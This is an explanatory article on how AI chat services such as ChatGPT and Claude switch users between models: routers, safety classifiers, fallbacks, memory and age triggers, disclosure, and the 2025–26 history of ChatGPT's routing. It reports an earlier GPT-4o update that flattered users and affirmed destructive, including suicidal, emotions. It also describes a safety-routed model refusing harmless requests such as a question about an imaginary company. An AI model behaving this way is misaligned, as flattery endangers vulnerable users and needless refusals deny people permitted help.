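# How AI Chat Services Switch Users to Weaker Models: Triggers, Disclosure and Trust

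## How a chat service decides which model answers

A consumer AI chat service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a website or app where a person types messages and a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, writes the replies. Each service looks like a single assistant but has several models that differ in ability, speed and running cost, and software chooses which one writes each reply. Users can usually pick a model from a menu, but the service may override their choice because of the subject of a message, information it has stored about the user, the user's estimated age, the account's history, or a usage limit the user has reached.

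People who notice a worse answer tend to call all of these a downgrade. The cases differ in what triggered the change, whether a different model answered or the same one answered worse, and whether the service told the user. These differences vary independently. For example, a stored memory can trigger a switch that comes with a prominent notice, while an ordinary usage limit can move someone to a smaller model with only a line in a help page as warning.

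### One menu, several models

The names in the menu correspond only loosely to models, and much of the choice of model is settled before the user types anything. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, a paying user who selects "GPT-6" gets GPT-6 Sol at every setting of the thinking slider except the top one, "Pro", which uses GPT-6 Astra. The name Sol does not appear in that menu entry. Users on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of an older family, even when they press "Think" for a harder question. In company workspaces, an administrator may control which models appear.

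### The path of one message

When a user opens a new conversation and asks for a short wedding speech, the service first looks up the account's plan, age category and any restrictions. It then gathers the context, which is everything the model will read before answering. The context includes the conversation so far, any files or search results, descriptions of the tools the model can use, and memory, which is information about the user that the service keeps and adds to later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, library files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. OpenAI explains elsewhere that relevant details from old conversations may be added to new ones, as custom instructions are. The request for a speech may be a small part of the text the model reads.

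A router, which is software that chooses which model answers a message, may examine this text next. *RouteJudge* (2026), a paper on comparing routers, describes their aim as a better trade-off among quality, cost and delay. Some routers compare the query with earlier ones for which the models' performance is known. Others predict how useful each model's answer would be for a given budget. Cascades, a third type, try a cheap model first and use a stronger one only if the first answer seems inadequate. Routers are usually tested on whether the model they pick scores well on a fixed benchmark. *RouteJudge* points out that this is different from picking the model users would have preferred, so a router can do well on this test and still annoy people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT's router of August 2025 chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation,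 the need for tools and explicit requests to think hard.

A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers for restricted content. OpenAI describes two tiers of checks for its GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the text goes to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to sort content by type of threat and block the high-risk types. On two of the three models, further classifiers monitor the model's internal numerical activity as it writes, and can pause the reply partway through while a second check runs.

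On a deliberately hard test set, the complete system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. These figures measure recall, the share of risky material that the system catches. They don't measure how many harmless requests it flags (false positives), which would be more useful to someone wondering why an innocent question went wrong.

OpenAI's classifiers, as described there, block the response. Anthropic often follows the block with a fallback. In general, a fallback passes a request to another, usually less capable, model after the selected one is blocked or unavailable. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for software developers, describes a narrower version in which only a safety classifier's decision triggers the fallback, while a request to an overloaded model returns an error. The classifier's decision comes back as a refusal with a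 category such as "cyber" or "bio", and the system sends the same request to a second model. If the classifier interrupts a reply that is already appearing on the screen, the second model continues from the partial text, and a marker in the data shows where it took over. For about an hour afterwards, requests in that conversation can go straight to the second model, which saves paying for an attempt that would probably fail again.

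The Claude app automatically switches flagged requests to a weaker model unless the user turns this setting off. When the setting is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic's earlier design for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also let users choose whether to continue the conversation on the older Sonnet 4. In products that developers build on Claude, switching is automatic only if the developer sets it up.

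Last, the service may show a model label, the name beside an answer that identifies the model that produced it.

### Three levels of trigger

A message-level trigger is something in the user's latest message that causes the service to switch models. For example, a user might ask Claude to run a penetration test, a simulated break-in, on their home network. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists penetration testing among the requests that may cause a switch from Claude Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The user can see the message that caused the switch and try rewording it.

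A context-level trigger is text the model reads other than the user's request. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the morning's email, which includes a newsletter about toxins. The request is harmless, but the newsletter could still trigger a switch. Anthropic states that its classifiers also review memory, connected services, search results and files.

An account-level trigger depends on who the user is. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day the account is used and how long it has existed. A teacher with a new account who spends every evening on school subjects might conceivably be misclassified as a minor, even after entering a correct birth date at registration, because the prediction can override it. By contrast, security specialists who prove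 their identity to OpenAI get fuller help from GPT-5.5 with defensive work.

The levels also affect one another. A message that triggers a fallback stays in the conversation's context. Anthropic warns that it may trigger another fallback after the user switches back to the stronger model, and suggests editing the message. Repeated flags can also count against the account. When an account crosses certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may review it, sometimes with human reviewers, and move it to a more restrictive configuration. For developers, if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning, and it cuts off access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

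### Why memory blurs the levels

A stored line such as "works in virology" is a context-level cause, because the model reads it as text, just as it reads an email or a file. But the service loads the line again when the user opens a new conversation. If that conversation is about a wedding speech, the classifier still receives the reference to virology, even though nobody has mentioned a virus. For the user, this is hard to distinguish from a flag on the account.

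Such lines accumulate with little effort from the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude saves memories on its own during a chat, including the user's role and professional context. The feature is on by default for individual plans. Anthropic leaves out sensitive matters such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, but a job in a laboratory falls under professional context. ChatGPT also saves memories on its own. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of its memory, reproduces an app notification about a memory the user had never explicitly asked it to save. However, ChatGPT does not search its whole history for every reply, so a line may appear in some conversations but not others.

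If a saved memory affects which model answers, the user can remove that cause by deleting the memory. This does not change marks on the account, such as an age estimate or a record of past flags. In both services, a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, so the user may need to delete it separately.

It is uncertain how much a line like this matters. Anthropic states that its classifiers read memory and that memory can trigger a fallback, but not how often this happens or whether an occupation alone would be enough. The statement is not evidence of a silent switch, because Anthropic promises on the same help page to show a notice whenever a fallback happens.

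OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier conversations that suggested a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence to others. A separate model writes them, and the company keeps them for a limited time, apart from ordinary memory. Although the summaries are a form of context, they stay with the person from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI states that switching Memory off does not disable such safety uses.

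### Four things users call a downgrade

In the simplest case, another model answers the request. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than the Opus series, passes biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. How much the user loses depends on the task. Anthropic expects Opus to give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable's classifiers stop. That is plausible for a student's question but less so for a researcher's, since the company advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research at present.

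A provider could also weaken the selected model, for example by giving it less time to reason or instructing it to hold back. Hidden weakening means deliberately lowering the quality of the selected model's answers without telling the user. Users can't detect this from the model label, because the label is still correct. A poor answer is also weak evidence, because a model can answer the same question well and badly on the same day.

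Applying stricter rules is also different from switching to a weaker model. When the age system moves an account to ChatGPT for Teens, the service may reduce graphic violence, romantic roleplay and material on extreme dieting. An adult moved there by mistake has good reason to be irritated, but the help page describes content safeguards and some feature limits, not a general loss of ability. A question about algebra should get the same answer as before. The safety summaries are another example of stricter rules. They make the model more cautious in a narrow set of conversations, and in OpenAI's internal tests users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without them.

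Finally, a usage limit moves the user to a smaller model regardless of the subject. On the $200 Pro plan, ChatGPT switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its Medium setting when the weekly allowance runs out. In mid-2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Go users 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours, then switched them to a mini version until the limit reset. As with a safety fallback, a different model answers, but the user gets the original model back by waiting rather than by rewording the question.

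A refusal belongs in none of these groups, because no other model takes over. For example, when someone tries to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5, Anthropic blocks the request, and the user knows they didn't get an answer.

### Why providers switch models

The simplest reason is cost. OpenAI lets company workspaces redirect automatically routed reasoning requests to a smaller model that uses no credits. Capacity also matters, since the limits on free GPT-5.5 use could vary with what OpenAI called "system conditions". On safety, Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could help people carry out large cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that it can offer the model to the public because of the safeguards. Legal duty affects at least the timetable. Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the age prediction system would reach the European Union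 later than other places to account for regional requirements.

Anthropic also limits help with building advanced language models, for more than one reason. Its developer documentation refers to commercial terms that restrict work on competing models, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

### Four degrees of disclosure

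The clearest way to disclose a switch is to notify the user when it happens. When a Claude request falls back to another model, the app explains this in the conversation and labels the answer. OpenAI's age system sends an email and a prompt when an updated estimate moves an adult account into the teen version. This announces the new rules once, rather than marking each answer they affect.

A label informs only users who look for it. After a fallback, Claude's model menu stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation, and someone who returns a week later may have little besides the menu and the label to remind them of the switch. Developers get even less notice when a later request goes straight to the second model, because the reply carries no handoff marker and their software has to check the fields that record which model ran. The Decoder described even weaker disclosure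 in ChatGPT, where users could learn of a switch only by asking the model about it. ChatGPT's "Sources" list, which can appear below a reply, shows which chats or files contributed to personalisation rather than which model answered, and OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete.

A service may also disclose switching through a general statement in its documentation. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" after a user reaches a thinking limit. A person who has read that knows a switch can happen but still cannot tell whether one affected the answer on the screen.

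The remaining possibility is a silent switch, in which the service changes the model without telling the user when it happens. The switch is still silent even if a help page mentions that such changes can occur.

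## Automatic model selection in ChatGPT, August to December 2025

### Routing as a way to save money

Researchers developed routing largely to cut costs. In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that companies' fees for access to language models differed by as much as a factor of 100. They proposed a cascade, a router that starts with a cheap model. Their system learned which combination of models suited which queries. In their experiments, it matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, or improved on GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost.

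A cascade runs the cheaper model first, which wastes computation when it discards the answer. The routers in *RouteLLM* (2024) avoid this by choosing a model based on the question alone. They learn mainly from human votes in about 80,000 "battles" on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), which analyzes the weaknesses of such routers, describes four ways of turning those votes into a prediction, from weighting past votes on similar questions to training a language model to make the prediction.

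In each case the router estimates the probability, p, that the strong model would give the better answer. It uses the strong model when p is above a threshold, such as 0.6, and the cheap one otherwise. Both models would probably name the capital of Peru correctly, so p is close to 0.5 and the cheap model answers. A request to find the error in a long proof might have a p of 0.9 and go to the strong model.

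The saving depends on how many queries clear the threshold and go to the strong model. If 30% do, and an answer costs 1 from the cheap model and 10 from the strong one, the average cost is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, compared with 10 if every query went to the strong model. A cascade that passed on the same 30% would cost 4, because every query would go through the cheap model first. *RouteLLM* reported cutting costs by more than half on popular benchmarks with little loss of quality. At these example prices, that would mean sending less than about 44% of queries to the strong model.

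Raising t saves more money and gives more people the weaker model, and the provider can do it without changing anything on the screen. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a later router whose operator can shift the balance between performance and cost while it is running, without retraining it. This would be convenient for a provider with overloaded servers, so a user who gets a poor answer might reasonably wonder where the provider has set the balance.

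### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 to Free, Plus, Pro and Team users on 7 August 2025. The *ChatGPT release notes* described it as "a single auto-switching system". Until then, users had picked from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that menu a "very confusing mess" in a press briefing, as Goldman reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025).

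GPT-5 was a set of models. OpenAI presented the fast one as the successor to GPT-4o and the "thinking" one as the successor to o3, a reasoning model. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, so they take longer and cost more. The router chose between the fast and thinking models using the signals described earlier, including explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

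OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals from real use, including when users switched models by hand, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. Switching to the thinking model after a thin answer is useful evidence of a routing mistake, but users may not switch if they don't know that a better answer was available. OpenAI did not disclose the router's design or training data, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* noted, so outsiders don't know whether it applied a threshold like *RouteLLM*'s.

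Usage limits also caused switching. When a user reached a limit, a mini version of each model handled the remaining queries, regardless of their difficulty. Paying users could bypass the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking, but the limits still applied to them.

OpenAI presented the design as a convenience, telling users in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that they no longer needed to choose the "right" model. TidBITS's *GPT-5 Reduces the Need to Choose Models in ChatGPT* (2025) also made an argument about quality. It said that the old default was a fast, weak model, and that many people had never seen what the better ones could do because they didn't know which of the confusing names to pick. A router could give these people a reasoning model even if they didn't know it existed.

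### A broken switch and a missing model

The router failed on the first day. On 8 August, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025). Altman did not say which model answered messages during the failure. Presumably the fast model answered questions meant for the thinking model. If so, this was a silent switch, though an accidental one, and users learned of it only the next day.

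Altman also announced changes to the "decision boundary", which determines which model answers a question, so that users would get the right model more often. This suggests that the breakdown was not the only problem. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering each query and to make thinking easier to trigger manually. 9to5Mac, a technology news site, reported the same fault and promise.

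At launch, OpenAI also made a change unrelated to the router: it removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu without warning. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users complained of broken workflows or suspected that the invisible router was sending all their queries to cheaper models, while others missed GPT-4o's personality. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work "was a mistake".

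Much of the commentary treated the two changes as one. Even a perfect router would not have satisfied users who missed GPT-4o, because it could not choose that model. Developers also complained of worse performance, but the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI sold to them gave direct access to the thinking model, so ChatGPT's router could not have caused problems there. Some of the disappointment was with GPT-5 itself. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that the improvement over GPT-4 was not noticeable enough.

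Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, offered Goldman another explanation for inconsistent answers, believing that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and joined the results, which introduced small contradictions. Jiaxuan You could not confirm this, and it doesn't match OpenAI's description of a router that picks one model or the other.

### The menu returns

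Within a week, on 12 August, OpenAI gave users back some control by letting them choose between "Fast", "Thinking" and "Auto", which kept the router. GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users, as Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* also reported, and a setting brought back o3 and several other models. Only Pro subscribers could use GPT-4.5, an older and very large model, because the chips needed to run it were scarce.

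OpenAI also raised the limit on GPT-5 Thinking for Plus users to 3,000 messages a week. When users reached the limit, ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5 Thinking mini. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, OpenAI had at first sharply reduced paying customers' allowance for reasoning, and it described the new limit as a "temporary increase".

Altman's promise about transparency led to a small change. Users could now see which model had written an answer by holding the pointer over the "Regenerate" button. They had to know where to find this model label, and they could see it only after the answer had arrived.

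Selecting "Thinking" did not guarantee a set amount of reasoning time. On 17 September OpenAI added a control for thinking time and made "Standard" the default. The previous default for Plus users became a separate option called "Extended", so a Plus subscriber who changed nothing got less reasoning time from the same model. Few people read release notes, but OpenAI announced the change there and let users restore the old setting, so it doesn't count as hidden weakening.

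OpenAI kept the router through the autumn. When it released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, Auto mode still sent each query to the model OpenAI considered best. GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model, could now do some light reasoning on harder questions, so the choice of model mattered a little less.

On 11 December, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". Users on higher plans kept automatic switching.

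### Whether the router served cost or quality

Some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to send expensive requests to cheap models and ration reasoning. Whether that is plausible depends on what access a user had before August 2025.

Most free users had been getting GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. According to figures from Altman reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the share of free users using reasoning models rose from under 1% before GPT-5 to 7% after it, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. These increases suggest that the router's main purpose was not to keep people away from the expensive model. At the example prices of 1 and 10, sending 7% of messages to the strong model raises the average cost from 1 to 1.63.

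The figures suggest that free users as a group got more reasoning than before. However, the figures count users rather than messages, and they do not separate people whom the router sent to the thinking model from people who selected it themselves. OpenAI may also have saved money elsewhere, for instance if the new fast model was cheaper to run than GPT-4o.

The suspicion is more convincing for subscribers who had been choosing o3 for everything. At the example prices, each of their answers had cost 10. If a router sent 30% of their messages to the strong model, the average would fall to 3.7, and they would notice the weaker model's answers to the other 70%. They also faced the reduced allowance for reasoning at launch, which OpenAI raised only after they complained. They had good reason to feel they were paying the same for less, though they were a minority of Plus subscribers if only 7%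 had been using reasoning models at all.

Critics also saw a commercial purpose. *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the router was the groundwork for making money from ChatGPT's enormous number of free users. OpenAI did start testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans on 9 February 2026, but it had already withdrawn automatic switching to reasoning from those plans, so the advertising did not depend on it. Platformer's columnist, who discloses having a partner at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote that platforms will push users to the cheapest option whenever they can. That general expectation is a fair reason for caution about letting a company choose the model, but it is not evidence about this router.

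A different economic argument, which You gave Goldman, is that routing lets a provider keep using older models for questions whose answers rarely change. That may be true for the industry, but it fits GPT-5 badly, since OpenAI removed its older models from the menu the day it launched the router.

The December change is better evidence that OpenAI was concerned about cost. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argued that the company was counting on many free users never checking which model they had. The argument is persuasive because most people leave defaults alone, and OpenAI itself described the Thinking model as solving harder tasks "more effectively and with more polish". After the change, free users who asked a difficult question would always get the weaker model unless they switched manually.

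OpenAI's official explanation is thin by comparison. It said free users could "still" select Thinking, which implies that the option already existed. The change removed automatic switching to Thinking. Users did gain some predictability, since a quick question would no longer cause a long wait, and speed may have been a real consideration. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, it said it had "observed users prefer faster responses".

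The critics' complaints about August and December conflict, at least for free users. If OpenAI saved money by withdrawing the router from them, then the router had been making them more expensive to serve. Routing probably improved answers for many people who had never used the model menu, but OpenAI later decided not to cover the cost for users who paid little or nothing. Settling the question would require data on how often the router sent hard questions to the fast model, and on whether the threshold changed when servers were busy. OpenAI's published descriptions of the router include neither.

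### How ChatGPT selects models in late 2026

Paying users lost the router gradually. In March 2026 OpenAI moved Auto out of the main menu and made it a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". In June it replaced the Thinking options with levels called Medium, High and Extra High, and let users choose whether Instant could switch up to Medium automatically. OpenAI's mid-2026 help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still called the product "a single auto-switching system".

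In August, OpenAI began using one model for both the instant answers and the deeper reasoning of Plus and Pro users, according to its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. When these subscribers switched from Instant to a higher level, the same model now spent longer reasoning. OpenAI had announced a plan to merge the models when it launched GPT-5 a year earlier.

On 14 September OpenAI also ended automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro users. According to a help page from October, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would no longer change the thinking level, although the 2025 router had checked for this kind of request. Company workspaces follow different rules, set out in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

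| Plan | Does ChatGPT add reasoning by itself under Instant? | How the user gets more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No, since December 2025 | Selects Think |
| Plus | No, since September 2026 | Selects Medium or High |
| Pro | No, since September 2026 | Selects Medium, High, Extra High or Pro |
| Business | Yes; the "Higher intelligence" setting controls this | Selects a level, or leaves it to ChatGPT |
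| Enterprise and Edu | No, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing | Selects a level that the workspace allows |

Model selection on the Business plan works most like the original router. Automatic reasoning can use up a person's reasoning allowance while the menu still shows Instant, so they may reach the limit without ever selecting a reasoning level.

OpenAI kept automatic switching for safety, which in 2025 included routing some emotional conversations, when it retired general automatic switching for Plus and Pro in September. It noted then that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". OpenAI repeated this on its help page in October but had removed the sentence by late November. The September notice remains in the release notes, and the deletion alone does not show that the practice has ended.

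ChatGPT also still switches users who reach usage limits, often to a model they cannot select. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini for people who had reached their limits and said the model would not appear in the menu because it was a fallback. Free and Go users have since gained unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, so ChatGPT no longer switches them for reaching an ordinary message limit. Paying users still have limits on reasoning, and ChatGPT shows when an allowance will reset if that information is available.

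Retiring a model can also change which model answers in an old conversation. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after bringing it back. When it retired GPT-5.2 in June, existing conversations continued automatically on the corresponding GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI now generally keeps a model available for 90 days after releasing its successor.

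The model behind the menu's "Latest" option changes over time. In the newest version of the menu, "Latest" means GPT-6.2 at every level from Instant to Extra High, and an earlier update moved people who had chosen it to GPT-6. Users who pick GPT-5.6 Sol by name stay on that model. The top option, 6 Pro, appears under "Latest" but disappears when the user selects GPT-6.2. OpenAI's release notes for 7 October 2026 list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users, but the late November version of its help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

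A correct model name also doesn't show how much reasoning the model did. In January 2026, while shortening GPT-5.2's Standard and Light thinking times, OpenAI also shortened Extended, which it restored on 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who had selected Extended got less reasoning than before under the same name. OpenAI disclosed the error afterwards and said it was unintentional, so this too falls short of hidden weakening.

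In April 2026, OpenAI introduced "Fast answers", which added another automatic choice. When ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready for a common factual question, it can give a quicker response that doesn't use memory or past chats. The feature is on by default, and users can turn it off in the Personalization settings.

The late November help page explains the menu in detail but does not mention a label on individual answers, either the "Regenerate" display of August 2025 or a replacement for it. In October 2025, OpenAI promised in its *Model Release Notes* that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked".

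## Switching on emotional topics and estimated age, September 2025 to 2026

OpenAI made that promise during a dispute over emotional conversations, which ChatGPT had begun sending to other models a few weeks earlier. This routing was meant for safety, and it overrode subscribers' choice of model. OpenAI introduced its age prediction system in January 2026. Adults complained that both systems treated them like children, but only the emotional routing switched them to a different model.

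### Why OpenAI rerouted distressed users

The concern began with GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, an update in spring 2025 made the model more flattering and submissive, and it even affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. OpenAI rolled the update back. In August, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had a history of mental illness, killed his mother and then himself. He had allegedly used ChatGPT to validate a belief that he was the target of a grand conspiracy, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the news site The American Bazaar. OpenAI also faced wrongful-death suits, including one over a teenage boy's suicide, and Panzer noted seven lawsuits alleging psychological harm in 2025.

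OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send "some sensitive conversations", for example those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. The plan was part of a 120-day programme that also included parental controls and easier access to emergency services.

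OpenAI based its argument on deliberative alignment, its method of teaching reasoning models the text of its safety rules and training them to work out how the rules apply before they answer. In its tests, these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate. Suppose someone has spent an hour telling GPT-4o about being followed, and then asks whether a neighbour is involved. A fast model may continue in the same tone. A reasoning model has more opportunity to identify the possible delusion behind the question and apply the rule against affirming delusions.

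The software developer Manton Reece (2025) welcomed the plan, arguing that ChatGPT should slow down and use its best reasoning model for a mental health crisis, as it would for any other hard problem. Reece only wished OpenAI had done this earlier. On this view the switch was an upgrade. It would also have cost OpenAI more, so saving money is an unlikely motive for the plan as the company first described it.

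### What subscribers found in late September

In late September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o found that GPT-5 was answering some of their messages. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a Plus subscriber wrote that chats with GPT-4o or ordinary GPT-5 moved after a while to a heavily restricted version of GPT-5 and stayed there, whatever the subscriber selected or talked about. It would not comment on the subscriber's appearance in a photo, and it refused to answer a question about an imaginary company. OpenAI's support staff attributed the switch to a test of "safety routing", but the subscriber suspected a bug.

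On 27 September, a user on X published data that showed the switches. ChatGPT's servers send the app technical data with each answer, including the name of the model. For some messages the name was "gpt-5-chat-safety", which did not appear in the menu. The Decoder reported a second unlisted model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which apparently handled requests for something potentially illegal.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges a day later, using a DeepSeek model to sort the data. The exchanges came from a user who called the assistant "Nexus" and had selected GPT-5 in its automatic mode, rather than GPT-4o. In the rerouted exchanges, the fields showed that an "autoswitcher" was on and that gpt-5-chat-safety had written the reply.

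The message "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus" triggered a switch, as did a question about how Nexus's opinion differed from the language model's. In Lex's best example, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while a similar request, "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", went to the safety model. Lex concluded that affection and the persona were triggering the switches, and that OpenAI's explanation about acute distress was false.

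The fields are good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes replaced the selected model, including for messages that showed no distress, but weaker evidence of the rule behind the switches. All the exchanges involved one user and one persona, and Lex does not report how many of the 48 were redirected. The two "distil" requests presumably came at different points in a conversation, so earlier text may have affected the routing. The published fields also don't include a reason for the switch. The name gpt-5-chat-safety could refer to a separately trained model or to GPT-5 with extra instructions, and it is not evidence of the quality of the answers.

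### OpenAI's explanation

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to the complaints in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system, which could switch to "a reasoning model or GPT-5" when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system routed each message separately, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

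This was broader than the plan of 2 September, which covered "acute distress". That phrase suggests a crisis, while emotional topics include a breakup, a eulogy or a quarrel with a parent. OpenAI had also promised to switch users to a reasoning model, but Turley's description allowed for GPT-5 as well, so the argument about deliberative alignment no longer applied to every switch.

Lex and The Decoder both contrasted the two descriptions. OpenAI's original wording gave acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation, so it allowed for switching in other cases. Still, few people who read it would have expected a compliment to trigger the router.

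Turley's description seems to conflict with the forum post by a user who could not get out of the restricted model. Both could be accurate if the router checks the whole conversation with each message, because one emotional passage could then trigger a switch on every later message, and the user would feel locked in.

These switches were silent because ChatGPT named the model only when asked, and users wouldn't think to ask unless they already suspected a switch. Even then, the answer might not identify the model that wrote the suspicious reply, because "Which model are you?" is a new message that a different model might answer.

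On 3 October, OpenAI again changed which model received sensitive messages, a month after arguing that distressed users needed a reasoning model. It updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, to recognise distress better, and said the updated model did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations and answered more quickly. From then on, sensitive messages went to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected Auto or any non-reasoning model, including GPT-4o.

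### How common these conversations are

OpenAI published its evidence for the update on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The company estimated how often users showed signs of serious trouble and compared the new GPT-5 Instant with earlier models.

| Subject | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Answers that followed OpenAI's rules in automated tests, August and October GPT-5 |
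|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

For the comparison with GPT-4o, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The automated tests used more than 1,000 conversations on each subject. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad answers, so the scores do not represent everyday use. It estimated that in real traffic, answers breaking its rules had fallen by 65% for the first two subjects and by about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the August version of GPT-5.

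OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model to follow them and then measured the results, so some improvement was to be expected. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, although the clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had set up. The ratings are also the most relevant figures for users whom the router moved away from GPT-4o. By those ratings, the new model was less likely than GPT-4o to give a harmful or unhelpful answer to someone who was suicidal or losing touch with reality.

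The estimates measure how common these conversations are, not how often ChatGPT switched models. Some users showed more than one kind of risk, so the three groups together come to less than 0.4% of weekly users. OpenAI did not report how many people the router affected, and that number could be much larger.

The reason is that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, a problem OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote on measuring rare events. The 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal thinking amounts to 500 in every million. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would find 450 risky messages and flag 9,995 harmless ones, or about 22 false positives for each risky message it caught. These error rates are invented, but they show how a fairly good classifier could produce both OpenAI's low estimates and many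 annoyed subscribers.

### Weaker or only more cautious

Subscribers described the replacement as an inferior model. The evidence suggests that the version of GPT-5 Instant that received sensitive messages from October was more cautious but lost little general ability. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions. The October version scored better in 12 of 13 categories of restricted content, including ones unrelated to mental health. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%.

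A drop of two percentage points in factual recall would be hard to notice in conversation, and the subscribers had complained about other things. Some missed GPT-4o's manner, some wanted a character to stay in character, and some got a refusal where they had expected an opinion. The addendum has no test of needless refusals, which would be the most useful measurement here, because refusing a harmless question about an imaginary company makes a model less useful for that question even if it knows a lot.

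Whether the new model was weaker also depends on which model the user had selected. Users who were switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking in September got a more capable model. The October rule also covered Pro subscribers using GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model. They might have noticed a loss in writing quality, but OpenAI's comparison does not include GPT-4.5. It also leaves out gpt-5-chat-safety, and it remains unknown whether that variant was less capable in September or merely stricter.

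### Protecting vulnerable users against their own choice

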